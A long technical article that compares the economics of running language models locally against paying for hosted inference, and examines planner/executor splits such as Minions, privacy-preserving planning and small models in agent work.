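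*Local AI Hardware* compares a $3,299 machine that writes 120 tokens a second with a hosted price of $0.34 per million tokens. The machine breaks even after 2.58 years of continuous use, or about 25 years if it is busy 10 per cent of the time. Including the cost of electricity would lengthen both periods. The article also cites an estimate that a company would need to generate about 500 million tokens a day for running a 70-billion-parameter model itself to be cheaper than buying the tokens. That is about 5,800 tokens a second, which no machine in this price range can write for a single user.

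The gap is wider at lower volumes. *Running LLMs locally vs paying for an API* finds that 500,000 tokens a day cost about $59 a month on an RTX 4090, including electricity, and $6 from a cheap hosting company.

The two costs came closest in a Hacker News thread in May, where the user datadrivenangel made every assumption as favourable as possible to Apple's chips and arrived at $0.40 per million tokens, compared with $0.38 on OpenRouter. datadrivenangel was replying to bastawhiz, who runs models on a Mac Studio a few times a week and thinks this makes economic sense as long as the machine was bought for another purpose.

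### Why data centres write tokens more cheaply

NVIDIA advertises that its B200 data-centre chip generates 60,000 tokens a second with gpt-oss-120b, at a cost of two cents per million tokens. These figures imply that an hour on the chip costs about $4.32. An hour on the EVO-X2 costs about $0.16, including electricity, averaged over three years of continuous use.

The B200 costs about 26 times as much per hour as the mini PC. Its memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second is about 31 times the mini PC's, so the two machines provide similar bandwidth for the money. Yet the B200 generates about 1,100 times as many tokens. Faster memory accounts for a factor of about 31, and the remaining factor of about 35 comes mostly from batching.

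Faster memory also makes large batches practical. A chip with little memory bandwidth could serve many users at once, but each would wait too long for every token. The B200 has enough bandwidth to serve many users and still generate each user's text faster than people read.

NVIDIA's figure is a seller's claim and probably describes ideal conditions. If a hosting company achieved only a tenth of the speed, its tokens would cost $0.20 per million. That is still a third of what hosting companies charged in August 2025 and a quarter of the EVO-X2's cost per token when it runs continuously.

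Batching also accounts for the 11- to 20-fold gain in accuracy per joule that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured on a B200 with 64 queries in a batch. With Qwen3-8B, energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548, while the chip's power rose from 255 watts to 883. These figures imply that the chip took about 40 seconds to finish all 64 queries, only about 1.6 times the 25 seconds it took for one query alone.

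The data-centre chips were more efficient even without batching. At a batch size of one, the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times more accuracy per joule than Apple's M4 Max running the same models. A chip from SambaNova, which designs inference hardware, gave 6.5 to 7.4 times more. Combined with the gain from batching, the B200's advantage at batch size one means that a B200 serving 64 people uses 28 to 31 times less energy per correct answer than an M4 Max serving one.

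The comparison at batch size one is less certain than the comparison of batch sizes. The study describes its main machines as drawing between 145 and 1,000 watts, and the 145 can only refer to the Mac, since every other chip in that range draws at least 295. But the study's measurements for the Mac run from about 240 to 305 watts. If the Mac drew 145 watts, most of the B200's advantage at batch size one would disappear, but the advantage from batching would remain.

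Energy matters less to the owner's budget than these ratios suggest. A Qwen3-8B query on the M4 Max used about 15,000 joules, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at American household prices. The machine is the larger expense, and data centres spread hardware costs over more tokens because customers in different places and time zones keep the chips busy. Compared with running around the clock, the hardware cost per token is twice as high for a hosting company whose chips are idle half the time, and 12 times as high for an owner who uses a machine for two hours a day.

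### What the routing simulation measures

The Stanford study's best-known argument for combining devices and data centres comes from a simulation of 80.2 million queries in one day. In the baseline, Saad-Falcon and colleagues sent every query to Qwen3-235B on an NVIDIA H200 data-centre chip, in batches of 16. In the alternative, a router sent easier queries to one of four small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b) on an M4 Max, which handled one query at a time.

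| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The perfect router sends the small models the 80.7 per cent of queries that they can answer. The less accurate routers save almost exactly 80 or 60 per cent as much, since every query they misjudge goes to the large model. A real router would also send some hard queries to a small model, which would answer them wrongly. The simulation leaves out this kind of error, so it cannot show how much accuracy a user would give up for the saving.

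Most of the saving comes from using smaller models, "not a hardware efficiency advantage", as Saad-Falcon and colleagues write. The study calculated costs from OpenRouter's hosted prices, even for the small models it treated as running on the Mac, and counted Qwen3-4B as free because OpenRouter listed it at zero. The 59 per cent is therefore what a customer would save by sending the same queries to small models in a data centre. It doesn't include the price of a Mac or its electricity.

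The energy column is harder to explain. Moving 80.7 per cent of queries saves 80.4 per cent of the energy, so each query that moves must use about 99.6 per cent less, assuming that easy and hard queries use similar amounts. But an M4 Max used about 15,000 joules per query with Qwen3-8B, so the large model would have to use about 4 million joules per query, or more than a kilowatt-hour. In the study's own tests, gpt-oss-120b used about 10,500 joules per query on a B200 without batching. Qwen3-235B is larger, but not several hundred times larger.

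Hosting the small models in a data centre would almost certainly save more energy than running them on Macs. Qwen3-8B used 548 joules per query on a B200 with a batch size of 64, about 1/28 of what it used on the M4 Max.

The simulation does make a good case for routing. TechSpot's *How "tokenomics" might save AI PCs* notes that many requests do not need a frontier model and presents this as an opportunity for PC makers, but it is just as much an opportunity for companies that host small models. Moving a query from Claude Fable 5.1 to a hosted gpt-oss-20b cuts the price of its output by 99.7 per cent. Moving it on to a laptop can save at most the remaining 0.3 per cent of the original price.

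### Claims that leave out the machine

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that running OpenJarvis on a device cuts "marginal API cost" about 800-fold. This figure counts only fees paid to outside companies. The paper sets the cost of local inference at zero and reports hardware and electricity separately, so the remaining cost on the device is presumably fees for outside tools such as web search. Halving those fees would raise the ratio to about 1,600 without changing the cost of running the model.

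Including the cost of the hardware makes the ratio much smaller. The paper lists a $3,499 Mac Studio that runs Qwen3.5-122B at 45 tokens a second. At two hours a day for three years, the hardware costs about $9.90 per million tokens. That is a fifth of Fable 5.1's output price, but much more than hosting companies charge for open models of that size.

AMD counts the price of the hardware but compares the local model with a frontier one. Its *Agent Computers* says the Ryzen AI Halo can save up to $750 a month in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fees and break even around the sixth month. Sonnet 4.5 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 20 to 25 times the August 2025 price of hosted gpt-oss-120b. If the Halo ran gpt-oss-120b, the same tokens would cost only $30 to $38 a month from a hosting company, and the $3,999 machine would take at least nine years to pay for itself.

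AMD's second example, a desktop with a workstation graphics card, breaks even around the third month. AMD assumes 18 million tokens a day and $64.80 a month for electricity. Running a 600-watt machine day and night at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost exactly that much, so AMD seems to have assumed that the machine is never idle.

Tunguz makes a similar comparison in *Qwen 9B Matches Frontier Models* (2026). He used about 20 million tokens on an average day, valued them at $9 per million, and found that a $5,000 laptop would pay for itself after 556 million tokens, or four weeks. But he was using Kimi K2.5, an open model, through a hosting company, so he was not paying frontier prices. Qwen3-8B, which is close in size to the model he recommends, cost between $0.035 and $0.138 per million tokens in August 2025. At those prices, the laptop would take 5 to 20 years to pay for itself at his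 rate of use.

Tech Times' *Local AI Inference Mini PC Now Runs 235B Models* (2026) compares AMD's $3,999 mini PC with cloud subscriptions costing $440 a month. The savings would cover the machine's price in nine months, but only if the owner cancels the subscriptions and is content with the local model for everything.

### Two cases with enough volume

Some users generate enough tokens for a local machine to compete with hosted open models. In *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (2026), the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reports that he processed 20 to 50 million tokens a day on a mini PC, and later 50 to 80 million after he bought another. He calculated that in two months he had saved about three-quarters of the price of the first machine, so it would pay for itself in under three months.

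He compared his costs with GPT-5.4 mini's prices, which are five to seven and a half times those of hosted gpt-oss-120b. At the open model's prices, payback would take about 13 to 20 months, still well within the life of the machine. If he had run a model the size of gpt-oss-20b, which costs even less to host, payback would take more than five years. He also bought his machines before the sharpest price increases, and few people process 20 million tokens a day.

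*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) makes the strongest case for local hardware in a controlled test. It tested models of 8 to 27 billion parameters in 79 configurations on Blackwell, NVIDIA's current generation of graphics chips. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, while cheap hosted services charged 40 to 200 times as much. At 30 million tokens a day, the hardware broke even in under four months.

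Thirty million tokens a day is 347 tokens a second around the clock, which suits a server with many users better than one person's PC. The low cost also depends on serving many requests at once, so the study is evidence for batching at home and does not contradict the data centres' advantage. At gpt-oss-20b's August 2025 output price, that volume would cost $4.20 a day, so an RTX 5090 bought for $2,500 would take about 20 months to pay for itself, without counting the rest of the PC or the electricity. If most of the tokens were input, which costs less, the card would take several years to pay for itself.

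A small office that keeps one such card busy could therefore save money. A person running several agents at once could also batch some requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest combining requests from different apps on one device, but they have not measured how much this would save.

### When the machine is already paid for

Some people already own a suitable machine because they edit video or play games, so they only need to count the cost of electricity. For the EVO-X2 running gpt-oss-120b, that is $0.15 per million output tokens, a quarter of the August 2025 hosted price. An owner who ran it two hours a day for a year would save about $65 compared with using a hosting company. With the dense 27-billion-parameter model, which costs $0.71 in electricity for the same number of tokens, the owner would pay more than the hosted price.

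The same reasoning applies to machines that stand idle at night. In eight hours, the EVO-X2 could write about 1.6 million tokens for $0.25 in electricity, while a hosting company would charge $0.95 for the same number. This suits jobs that can wait until morning, such as sorting documents. Saving about 70 cents a night is a reason to use a machine someone already has, but a poor reason to buy one.

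People also value not having to pay by the token. ZyVOP puts the cost of an agent that uses hosted models at $10 to $20 a day, which gives a user who pays by the token a reason to stop it early. On a local machine, an agent that goes wrong and reads 1.5 million extra tokens adds a few cents of electricity and, on a DGX Spark, about 22 minutes of waiting. But an EVO-X2 running gpt-oss-120b can write at most about 4.8 million tokens a day, however much its owner is willing to pay.

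Finally, hosted prices may rise. Sagrista Selles thinks DeepSeek's price of $0.28 was heavily subsidised, and O'Claire asks whether companies are selling open models at a loss to drive prices down. The price of gpt-oss-120b is less likely to be subsidised, because companies that host it did not develop it and have little to gain from promoting it at a loss. If its price rose by as much as DeepSeek's, to between $1.38 and $2.76 per million output tokens, the EVO-X2 would break even at 6 to 13 hours of use a day. An agent that works through the night could run for that long, but most people use a model far less.

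Someone who buys a machine to protect against higher hosted prices could end up paying more than necessary if those prices fall. If hosted prices kept halving every seven and a half months, they would fall about 27-fold over the machine's three-year life. Some of that decline comes from smaller models doing the work of larger ones, and the owner could run the smaller models too. The rest comes from better chips and larger batches in data centres, which would not benefit the owner's machine.

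## Dividing a task between a remote planner and a local executor

Requests that a router sends to a frontier model often still contain a lot of easy work. A question about a company's annual report may need good judgement at the start and a little arithmetic at the end, but nearly all the tokens are used to read a hundred pages and find two numbers. Under the split claim, a cheaper model does the reading, and the expensive one only plans the work and draws the conclusion.

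### Route, escalate or split

A router chooses between the local and remote models before either starts. It is usually a small classifier trained on prompts that the local model has already tried, each labelled as a success or failure. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* that the classifier sees only the prompt, and that similar-looking prompts can differ greatly in difficulty. A small model can quickly find positive whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², but no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. A router that could tell these two prompts apart would have to do much of the reasoning itself. The training labels also go out of date whenever the owner installs a better local model.

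With escalation, the local model tries first, and the software sends the request to the hosted model only if the answer looks wrong. This avoids having to predict how hard a request is, but the answer has to be checked, which is easy for code with tests and hard for a legal summary. The user also waits for a failed local attempt before each escalated request. Fang and colleagues train the local model to decide when to escalate. It earns a reward for answering correctly itself, and a smaller one for calling the hosted model if that model answers correctly. A limit on the ratio of hosted to local answers stops it from calling the hosted model every time. With the limit at 0.25, it can pass on at most one request in five.

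Both methods send the whole request, including any attached document, when they use the data centre. Splitting the task sends less data, because the document can stay on the device while the two models exchange instructions and findings. The planner then has to identify in advance which steps the task involves and which of them a small model can do.

| Arrangement | What it needs to know in advance | What leaves the device |
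|---|---|---|
| Route whole requests | How hard a request is before any model has tried it | The whole request, if the router picks the hosted model |
| Try locally, then escalate | Whether a finished answer is right | The whole request, if the local answer fails the check |
| Split one task | Which steps the task has, and which ones a small model can do | The question and the local model's findings |
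| Tune the local system beforehand | What kind of tasks the user will bring | Records of past runs, during tuning only |

Some systems divide the work more finely. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes routers that work token by token and call the large model only for the most important tokens. *HERA* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assigns each step of an agent's task separately. In other designs, the local model leads and consults a stronger hosted model.

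### Minion: two models in conversation

The best-known test of the split is *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, February 2025), from a Stanford group. It used three sets of questions about long documents. FinanceBench supplied 64 numerical questions about company filings averaging 143,000 tokens, LongHealth supplied 400 about patients' medical records, and QASPER supplied 500 about research papers. The hosted model was GPT-4o, and the local models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

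In Minion, the simpler of their two protocols, both models receive the question, but only the local model has the document. The hosted model requests information from the local model until it can answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The data centre never processes the document, so the cost of using the hosted model fell about 30-fold. Accuracy fell from 72.4 per cent for GPT-4o with the full document to 63.0 per cent for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.1 8B. On the research papers, the pair scored 45.0 per cent, below the 53.8 per cent that Llama reached alone.

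Narayan and colleagues traced the losses to two weaknesses and measured each with Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller local model.

The local model struggled with instructions that had several parts. It correctly answered 70.3 per cent of questions with one part, 39.8 per cent with two, 19.5 per cent with three and 14.8 per cent with four. Even if an answer counted only when every part was right, a model that answered each part independently with 70.3 per cent accuracy would get all four right 24 per cent of the time. Bundling the parts therefore seems to cause additional errors. GPT-4o often sent bundled requests when left to chat freely.

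Long inputs also lowered accuracy, though less steeply. On a simple extraction task, the model scored 59.4 per cent with a 512-token passage and 46.1 per cent when the same passage was placed among 127 others, about 65,000 tokens in all.

Memory is another obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B uses 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so it would need about 19 gigabytes to hold a 143,000-token filing. A 16-gigabyte laptop could not run the conversation without compressing the cache.

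### MinionS: code that hands out small jobs

The second protocol, MinionS, avoids both weaknesses by giving the local model single-step jobs on short pieces of text. The planner has to split up a document it hasn't seen, so it writes a program to do this, and the user's machine runs the program.

Narayan and colleagues illustrate the method by asking for the chip maker AMD's depreciation and amortisation margin in 2015, as a percentage. This margin is the year's charges for equipment and other long-lived assets losing value, divided by revenue.

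GPT-4o receives the question and a description of the available chunking tools, but not the filing. It has to know from its training that an American annual report gives revenue in the income statement and depreciation in the cash-flow statement. It writes a short Python function with one loop over pieces of the document and another over instructions. One instruction in the example is to find total revenue for 2015, with the income statement as a suggested place to look, and to abstain if the figure isn't there. A second would be to find depreciation and amortisation. Under the prompt for this set of questions, GPT-4o must not create jobs that require calculation, so the local model only has to find numbers.

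The laptop then runs the function. If the function splits a 100-page filing every five pages, it creates 20 chunks and 40 jobs, each with about 7,000 tokens of text. The function stays the same length however many jobs it creates, so a longer filing adds almost nothing to what GPT-4o writes. Llama works through the jobs in batches. For each job, it either abstains or returns an answer, a brief explanation and a quotation from the text. Most chunks contain neither figure, so Llama abstains on most jobs, and the software discards those responses.

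GPT-4o receives the remaining findings. AMD (2016) reported revenue of $3,991 million and depreciation and amortisation of $167 million, so the margin is 4.2 per cent. (Narayan and colleagues print the answer as a dollar amount, which can't be right for a percentage.) The results also list a depreciation figure of $164 million, which leaves out the amortisation of assets that came with acquisitions and would give 4.1 per cent. A local model that reads one chunk at a time has no access to a figure in another chunk. GPT-4o receives both figures with their quotations, so it can choose between them. If findings are missing or contradict one another, it can send out another round of jobs, for example on the cash-flow pages alone.

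Chunking also suits the hardware. A 7,000-token chunk needs less than one gigabyte of cache, so an ordinary laptop can process several at once. Eyuboglu, Biderman and Narayan note in a blog post, also called *Minions*, that a back-and-forth chat leaves a graphics card mostly idle because there is nothing to batch. MinionS is one of the few ways a single user can produce a large batch.

### Accuracy and cost

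The table shows the share of questions each arrangement answered correctly with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model. The costs are averages per question at GPT-4o's January 2025 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Arrangement | Company filings | Patient records | Research papers | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full document | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | $0.233 |
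| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 44.4% | $0 |
| Minion | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| MinionS | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% | 70.9% | $0.042 |

MinionS reached 97.9 per cent of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18 per cent of the cost. It closed 95 per cent of the accuracy gap between Llama, the local model, and GPT-4o, while Minion closed 66 per cent. Narayan and colleagues write at one point that Minion closed 87 per cent of the gap, but that figure is Minion's accuracy as a share of GPT-4o's.

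Whether GPT-4o is worth the extra money over MinionS depends on what a mistake costs. Moving from Minion to MinionS costs 3.4 cents more per question and gives 7.9 more correct answers per hundred, or about 43 cents for each extra correct answer. Moving from MinionS to GPT-4o with the full document costs about $13 for each extra correct answer. An auditor would readily pay that, but a student probably wouldn't. The accuracy gap between MinionS and GPT-4o may be partly chance, since it amounts to about one question on the company filings.

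The test favours the split in one respect, because the team lengthened the documents by adding the records of ten other patients to each medical question and ten other papers to each research question. Using GPT-4o alone therefore meant paying for it to read eleven papers when one would do. A single paper of average length is about 5,000 tokens, which GPT-4o could have read for about 1.3 cents, less than the 1.9 cents that MinionS cost on the padded version. MinionS would also have sent less text on a single paper, but the planner's instructions are about as long however short the document is. The split saves money only when the document is much longer than the messages about it.

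The results also reflect some human help, because the team wrote separate prompts for each of the three sets. The prompts for patient records and research papers include a sample program for the planner to follow. A general assistant would be given documents that nobody had written prompts for.

### What more local work buys

MinionS has several settings that give the local model more to do. Each raised accuracy but also raised the bill for the hosted model, because GPT-4o had more local answers to read. The table shows the effects for the patient records and research papers.

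| Change | Gain in accuracy | Tokens the hosted model reads |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 16 instructions per round | up to 14 points | about 2 times as many |
| From 100 pages per chunk to 5 | 11.7 points | 2.4 times as many |
| From 1 to 32 attempts at each job | 7.4 points | 5 times as many |

Repeated attempts were the worst value. With more than 16 attempts, the answers differed so much that GPT-4o had trouble picking the right one. Giving more than 16 instructions per round also lowered accuracy.

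Allowing Minion five rounds of exchange instead of one also raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, at a cost of about 0.6 cents per additional round.

A weaker local executor lowers accuracy and raises the cost of the hosted model. On questions about company filings, GPT-4o processed about 16,000 tokens per question with Llama 3.1 8B as the executor and about 24,700 with Llama 3.2 3B, because the smaller model returned more irrelevant material. Accuracy fell from 80.4 to 72.6 per cent. With a 1-billion-parameter executor, MinionS reached only about half the accuracy of GPT-4o alone.

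The choice of planner matters even more. With Llama 3.2 3B doing the local jobs each time, MinionS answered 17 per cent of the questions about filings correctly when GPT-3.5 planned, 67 per cent with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and 78 per cent with GPT-4o. This supports the idea behind the split, that a large model is worth paying for to do the planning. The arrangement also depends on recent models. With the best models of November 2023, MinionS would have averaged 26 per cent on patient records and research papers, compared with 66 per cent with those of July 2024.

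### Costs and delays the study leaves out

Narayan and colleagues count local work as free, and they acknowledge that this ignores the price of the machine and its electricity. The previous section's figures allow a rough estimate of that cost. A DGX Spark that did nothing but read, day and night, would cost about $0.04 per million tokens, so reading a 143,000-token filing once would cost about 0.6 cents. For an owner who uses it two hours a day, the cost is about 7 cents, which is more than the 5.3 cents MinionS spent on GPT-4o for the same question. The combined 12 cents is still less than half of the 26 cents for GPT-4o alone.

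The machine may have to read the filing more than once, because each chunk gets several instructions. The finance prompt puts the text before the instruction, so software that keeps the cache can reuse it for the next instruction on the same chunk.

The study also never measures how long the user waits. An appendix instead derives an upper limit on the time MinionS takes relative to the hosted model alone:

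time ratio < 1 + (1 + a) × (F_remote ÷ F_local) × (L_local × d_local) ÷ (L_remote × d_remote)

F is a machine's peak arithmetic speed, L is the number of layers in a model, d is the width of each layer, and a is the length of the findings returned to the planner divided by the length of the document. In the team's example, an RTX 4090 runs Llama 8B and a server with eight H100 chips runs a 405-billion-parameter Llama. The server is 50 times as fast, L × d for the local model is about a sixteenth of the remote model's, and a is 0.2, so MinionS takes at most 4.75 times as long as the remote model working alone. Each further round can add up to the same amount of time again.

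The limit is loose in that example, because comparing the two models' sizes exactly would lower it to about two. But it relies on peak speeds, which real chips don't reach, and an RTX 4090 is much faster than most people's computers. For a computer with a quarter of the 4090's arithmetic speed, the formula gives a limit of 16. At the speed that a tester measured with gpt-oss-120b, a DGX Spark would need about two minutes to read the filing once. At the rate Jin and colleagues give for data centres, a hosted model would need less than 18 seconds. A two-minute wait is acceptable for a report that someone will read later, but it would be irritating in a conversation.

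### The same question at late-2026 prices

GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model, and the best models cost more. The table applies the newer prices from the previous section to the average number of tokens the hosted model read and wrote per question about a company filing. GPT-4o alone read 103,040 tokens and wrote 320. With MinionS it read 15,990 and wrote 1,290, and with Minion it read 880 and wrote 460.

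| Hosted model | Reads the whole filing | MinionS | Minion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, January 2025 | $0.26 | $0.053 | $0.007 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $1.05 | $0.22 | $0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.21 | $0.045 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.079 | $0.018 | $0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hosted, August 2025 | $0.016 | $0.003 | less than $0.001 |

MinionS still cuts the bill by a factor of four to five. With Fable 5.1, that saves 82 cents per question, which matters to someone who asks dozens a day. Anthropic's software now splits the same text into more tokens, which raises the bill with and without MinionS by about the same proportion.

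MinionS saves less when the hosted model reasons at length, as current frontier models usually do. The user pays for that reasoning as output, and MinionS calls the hosted model at least twice, once to plan and once to conclude. If each call to Fable 5.1 used 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which would cost 25 cents, reading the whole filing would cost $1.30 and using MinionS would cost 72 cents. The saving would shrink from a factor of nearly five to less than two.

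Repeated questions also favour the hosted model. Once Anthropic has stored the filing, it charges $0.25 per million tokens to use it again, so a second question costs about 4 cents. MinionS would still cost about 22 cents per question. From the sixth question about the same filing, having the hosted model read all of it is cheaper overall, as long as the stored copy lasts.

A hosted small model could also do the executor's jobs. Reading the filing twice with gpt-oss-20b, once for each instruction, would have cost about one cent at August 2025 prices. As with routing, most of the saving comes from using a small model rather than from running it on the user's machine.

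The small models have also improved. Narayan and colleagues expect better local models to make the split cheaper, because they compress a document into fewer tokens for the planner. But better local models can also answer more questions alone, with no need to pay for a planner. On research papers, Llama 3.1 8B alone was already within 4.4 points of MinionS in 2025.

### Plain retrieval as a rival

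Retrieval is a much simpler way to shorten a document. Software picks out the passages that best match the question and sends only those to the hosted model. It can match by keywords, using a standard method called BM25, or by embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. Keyword search runs on any laptop and needs no local language model.

Narayan and colleagues tested retrieval on the company filings, cutting them into passages of 1,000 characters. GPT-4o scored higher with 50 or more passages from keyword search than with the whole filing, probably because the passages contained less irrelevant text. Fifty passages come to about 12,500 tokens, fewer than the 16,000 that MinionS sent. At Fable 5.1's prices, retrieval would cost about 14 cents per question, compared with 22 for MinionS. Only the Minion chat was cheaper for the quality it reached. Retrieval is therefore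 hard to beat for finding a figure in a known part of a document.

It did badly at summarising novels, where the material is spread through the whole book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full text | 3.06 |
| MinionS | 3.01 |
| Keyword retrieval | 2.48 |
| Embedding retrieval | 2.38 |

MinionS nearly matched GPT-4o while sending it about 11,500 tokens per book instead of 108,000. The retrieval methods were unlikely to do well, because the software searched each novel for passages similar to the instruction "Summarize the provided text". No passage in a novel resembles that instruction, so the 15 passages returned were close to a random sample. Even with a better search phrase, 15 passages could not convey a novel's plot. MinionS has a real advantage when every part of a document contributes to the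 answer.

### Planning without seeing private data

MinionS keeps the document on the device, but it is not a privacy measure, and Narayan and colleagues don't present it as one. The findings sent to the planner contain direct quotations, and for a question about a patient's tumour markers, those quotations are the sensitive part of the record. Retrieval exposes more because it sends whole passages.

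Wang and colleagues sort the stricter designs into two groups. In the first, the local model filters what goes to the data centre, either by removing names and other identifying details or by sharing only what the task requires. In the second, the local model keeps all the private information and the hosted model contributes only general knowledge. For example, the hosted model outlines an email, and the local model fills it in from the user's correspondence.

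*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) lets a hosted model plan work on private files without access to the files themselves. Software on the device turns the files into an abstract graph of the kinds of objects, how they relate and what actions are possible, leaving out names and contents. The hosted planner receives only this graph and a list of permitted operations, and returns a plan. A local gatekeeper program checks each step, runs it on the real files and cleans the results before sending any back. It also limits how much can be disclosed about each object (a "disclosure budget"), because details that are harmless separately can together identify a file.

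Yu and colleagues state the protection as a limit on the planner's chance of identifying a particular object:

probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/k + δ

Here k is the number of objects that fit the same abstract description, and δ is a small allowance for error. If 20 files share a description and δ is 0.01, the planner can guess the right one at most 6 per cent of the time. A planner that already suspects what software a company uses may still recognise it from the structure of the graph, and Yu and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. In their tests, none of the items they had marked as sensitive reached the planner, and its plans were nearly as good as with full access.

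The other approach sends the planner even less information. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026), the hosted model writes a complete program from the user's request alone. The program runs on the device and calls a small local model only where it has to interpret private text. In one example, a user asks to repay Kristin for some groceries, according to their text messages, and then message her. The program takes 17 steps, and 16 of them are ordinary code that looks up the contact, fetches the messages and makes the payment. The remaining step uses the local model to find how much Kristin said the user owes.

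A fixed rule could not do that step reliably, because the conversation may mention other sums of money. But the question is narrow, and a very small model can usually answer it. For questions with short answers, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the same reply as a 9-billion-parameter one 91.6 per cent of the time. Two runs of the larger model matched 97 per cent of the time.

If the program fails, the device sends the error message back and the planner writes a new version, up to five times in all. Error messages can contain private text. Radovič and colleagues checked 2,917 of them and found the contents of messages, notes or files in 12, or 0.4 per cent. They plan to have the local model clean the messages before the device sends them. Mistakes are also harder to repair because the planner cannot look at the data to see what went wrong. When the local model could not find what the program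 asked for, the next version failed for the same reason 55.6 per cent of the time. The method improved on programs without a local model but completed fewer tasks than a hosted agent that reads everything.

Neither design hides the request itself. In the grocery example, the request sent to the hosted planner reveals that the user owes Kristin money, and only the amount and the conversation stay private. Radovič and colleagues assume that requests contain nothing sensitive, which is a strong assumption for a personal assistant.

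### Tuning the local system beforehand

In OpenJarvis, the Stanford group's framework for personal assistants, the hosted model does its planning before the user asks anything. It improves the local system, which then runs without it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe each assistant in one configuration file, which covers the model, the software that runs it, the agent's prompts and working method, and its tools and memory. A frontier model can edit all of these. Tuning repeats a cycle:

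1. The local system attempts a set of tasks and records what it did.
2. The frontier model reads the records and groups the failures by cause. For example, the local model may miss questions about appointments because it never opens the calendar.
3. It proposes changes, such as a clearer description of the calendar tool, a different prompt or further training of the local model's weights.
4. The software tests the changed system on tasks that it has set aside. It keeps the change only if the targeted group of failures improves and no other group gets worse by more than one percentage point.

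The cycle ends when five sessions in a row bring no improvement or the budget runs out. If a suggestion fails the test in step 4, the system returns to its previous state, so a bad suggestion does little harm.

Tuning raised the local models' scores by an average of 13 to 32 points across eight benchmarks. Earlier methods, which adjust only the prompts, gained 4 to 5 points on the three benchmarks where the team compared them. Most of the accepted edits changed the software around the model, while changes to its weights made up 16 to 44 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The team estimates that for someone who makes 100 requests a day, the tuning would cost less than a tenth of a cent per request when spread over six months, which implies a one-off bill of no more than about $18.

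The gains may be smaller in daily use. The set-aside tasks used to choose edits come partly from the same public benchmarks that supply the final scores, which tends to favour edits that suit those benchmarks. PinchBench, on which a tuned 9-billion-parameter model reached 100 per cent, has only 23 tasks.

Tuning also reduces privacy, because the frontier model has to read records of what the assistant did, and the most useful records are those of the user's real work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues send only records that pass their eligibility rules. A user who wants nothing to leave the device could tune on public tasks instead, but the system would then learn less about that user's own files and habits. If those habits change, the user has to choose between tuning again with new records and keeping a system that fits their old habits.

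## Checking whether the split holds up in agent work

The document questions in the previous section suited the split unusually well. MinionS gave the local model dozens of independent jobs, so a misread page spoiled only one finding, which the planner could compare with the others. But when an agent books a trip or repairs a program, each step builds on earlier results. Tests of agents show a smaller and less reliable benefit, and in one phone system the split saved almost nothing.

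### Why agents are a harder test

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a task takes 50 steps and the executor gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 61 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, the figure is 8 per cent. Real agents do better because they can notice a mistake and go back, but every repair adds steps, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

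Plans also go out of date. A plan written before the website is opened cannot account for a full hotel or a search form that has moved. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026), in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and let the planner revise its plan as results came in. The planner made at least one change on 46 per cent of desktop tasks and on 75 per cent of long web tasks.

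An agent's planner also needs more information than a planner for document tasks. In MinionS, the local model could send the planner a few figures with their quotations. An agent's planner has to know which files have changed, what is on the screen and which forms are half filled in. Some of this information is lost when a step ends, so the planner receives it only if the executor reports it during the step.

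### The case for small models in agents

Researchers at NVIDIA have made the best-known argument that small models can do most agent work. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough to serve one user's agent. As of 2025, the paper counts most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

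They argue that an agent uses only a few of a general model's skills, such as choosing a tool, filling in its fields and summarising the result, because the prompts and surrounding software confine the model to those tasks. A small model trained on those prompts should therefore be good enough. It may even be better, because the software that reads the model's output breaks when the format varies, and a small model can be trained to use a single format.

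Belcak and colleagues also estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model requires a tenth to a thirtieth of the waiting time, energy and computation of serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can retrain a small model in a few hours on a graphics chip. They can log every call an agent makes and use the successful ones to train a replacement model. Large models would still handle open conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, proposes nearly the same split, reserving large models for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and synthesising long texts.

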